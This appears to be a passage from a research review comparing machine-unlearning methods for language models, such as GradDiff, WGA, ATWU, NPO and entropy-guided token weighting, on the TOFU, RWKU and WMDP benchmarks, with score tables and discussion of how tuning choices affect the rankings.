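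Even a retain loss works only with suitable settings. Yin and colleagues found that GradDiff badly damaged Llama-3.1-8B on the 10% split. When Yüce and colleagues ran GradDiff on the same model and split, the model's general text stayed close to the original's, with a win rate of 48.0 and almost no change in repetitiveness, but its score on retain questions still fell by 17.3%.

### Little evidence about fluency

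The four arms differ little on general text. The original model has a repetitiveness score of 559 and, by definition, a win rate of 50. Every arm scores slightly higher on both measures, including GradDiff, which has the worst net score. Yüce and colleagues attribute such small improvements to side effects or noise. Neither uniform weighting nor the plain loss visibly harmed general writing in these runs, so there was no such damage for the labels to repair.

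No score in the comparison measures the fluency of the model's answers to forget-set questions. Those answers could still be gibberish, as most of GradDiff's were in the experiments by Peleg and colleagues, and the judge would count gibberish as successful forgetting. Tuning wouldn't have ruled it out either, because settings were selected by how much of the recorded answers the model could complete.

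Xu and colleagues rated the fluency of forget answers in *ReLearn*, but they did not test labelled tokens with the same loss. The two-by-two comparison, with a readability score for forget answers, would answer the question about fluency directly.

### Larger models and other targets

Yüce and colleagues tested the oracle labels only on the 1B model and the 10% split. For other models or splits, the nearest substitute is a pair of comparisons. Comparing GradDiff with WGA shows the effect of the loss, and comparing WGA with ATWU mainly shows the effect of token weights.

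| Model and TOFU split | GradDiff | WGA | ATWU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 1% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.5 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 5% | 8.4 | 35.1 | 45.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% | 24.8 | 41.5 | 78.1 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1% | 2.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | 0.0 | 68.0 | 78.2 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10% | 22.4 | 62.1 | 91.7 | 43.0 |

On the 8B model, the saturated loss alone adds 40 to 68 points, and learned weights add at most another 30. On the 1B model, the weights add more than the loss on two of the three splits. The form of the loss may matter more in larger models, but two model sizes and single runs are not enough to establish a trend.

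Both effects were much smaller on RWKU, where Yüce and colleagues made the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini forget ten famous people at once. GradDiff scored 45.2, WGA 51.9 and ATWU 58.7. The forget set consisted of paragraphs about these people, but the test used separate questions, so the model had to suppress the facts in a form it had not been trained on.

Here the researchers also added ATWU's weights to three other losses that normally cover a whole answer:

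| Loss | Net score, uniform | Net score, learned weights | Gain | Win rate, uniform | Win rate, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| NPO | 8.5 | 18.9 | 10.4 | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| SimNPO | 22.1 | 37.8 | 15.7 | 45.5 | 43.5 |

DPO, NPO and SimNPO all improved on both forgetting and retention when tokens were weighted unequally, which is good evidence that uniform weighting does harm in losses other than plain gradient ascent. The reported DPO gain is too small, because uniform DPO lost more on retain questions than it gained in forgetting, and its score of −4.7 was recorded as zero. The SimNPO gain may be overstated, because the researchers kept the total weight on each answer unchanged for DPO and NPO but not for SimNPO, so the SimNPO version also changes how soon the pressure to forget weakens.

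The choice of loss still mattered more than the weights. Uniform GradDiff scored higher than any of these three losses with learned weights. General replies did not consistently improve either, and with DPO they became clearly worse.

### Conflicting rankings and tuning

The experiments with Entropy-guided Token Weighting (ETW) in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* suggest a larger benefit from token weights. ETW uses the same plain loss as uniform gradient ascent, so the two methods differ only in their weights. The table shows TOFU forget quality as a negative base-10 logarithm, averaged over the three splits. Lower is better, and values below 1.3 pass the usual test. All methods include a retain loss.

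| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform gradient ascent | 2.08 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| Entity mask | 2.80 | 2.91 | 6.26 |
| Noun mask | 1.69 | 2.91 | 4.65 |
| WGA | 1.00 | 2.94 | 3.47 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| ETW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.18 |

On the 1B model, entropy weights brought the average from 2.08 to 0.26 and reduced the drop in model utility from 8.5% to 6.3%. So good weights can make the plain loss work, at least by this measure. But NPO, another uniform loss, also passes on all three models and has the best forget quality on Llama-2-7B, though it loses slightly more utility than ETW (3.6% against 2.3%). Both masks did worse than uniform gradient ascent on the two larger models.

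The entity mask's poor average on the 1B model comes from the 10% split, where it scored 7.97. On the other two splits it scored 0.41 and 0.04, compared with 3.37 and 0.24 for uniform gradient ascent. Some of the failures on Llama-2-7B seem to result from how the researchers chose each method's settings. They multiplied the forget-quality figure by the percentage loss of utility and took a low result. A model that has hardly changed loses almost no utility, so it can get a low result without forgetting anything. On the 5% split, the chosen entity-mask model had exactly the same forget quality as the model before unlearning.

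Both studies test the 1B model on the 10% split, and their rankings of the four methods there differ only in where they place ETW. Both rank NPO above WGA and uniform gradient ascent with a retain loss last. ETW comes first in its own study but third in the tests by Yüce and colleagues, just behind WGA.

Tuning could explain much of that change. The ETW study computed entropies at a temperature of 1.5, while the search by Yüce and colleagues selected 0.16. If both define temperature the same way, the lower value makes the model's predictions look far more certain and concentrates the weight on the few tokens where they remain uncertain. The two versions of ETW would then apply the forget loss to rather different tokens.

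The studies also tuned for different goals. The ETW study tuned partly for forget quality itself. ETW also had a temperature to adjust for each model and split, while most of its competitors kept a fixed exponent. Yüce and colleagues gave each method the same number of trials but selected settings by extraction strength, which is easier to compute than the judge's score. WGA and SatImp were almost equal on extraction strength (0.696 and 0.704), but their net scores were 41.5 and 60.7. Differences of this size between two tuned methods may be weak evidence of which one is better at its best settings.

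RMU, a method outside this family, shows how much tuning can change a ranking. It disturbs a model's internal activations on forget text instead of lowering token probabilities. Wang and colleagues had found it weaker than several other methods on TOFU. After a wider search over settings, including which layer to modify, it scored 85.9 on the 8B model, second among the methods that left general text intact.

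Better tuning would not remove every conflict between the two studies, because they measure different outcomes. Forget quality increases as the unlearned model becomes more like a retrained one, while the judge-based score keeps rising until no answer can be recovered, even by a lucky guess. ETW could therefore come closer to retraining and still get a lower judge-based score.

One way to reduce the effect of tuning is to compare methods at the same level of damage. The ETW study did this with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and computer security, by choosing settings that lowered each model's MMLU accuracy from 45% to about 35%. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 53.0% to 39.8% with uniform gradient ascent, 37.3% with NPO, and 36.5% with both ETW and the entity mask. On the security questions, ETW and uniform gradient ascent had the same accuracy, 29.8%.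 At equal damage, choosing tokens lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most about three points more than uniform gradient ascent did, and by less than one point more than NPO did on biology.
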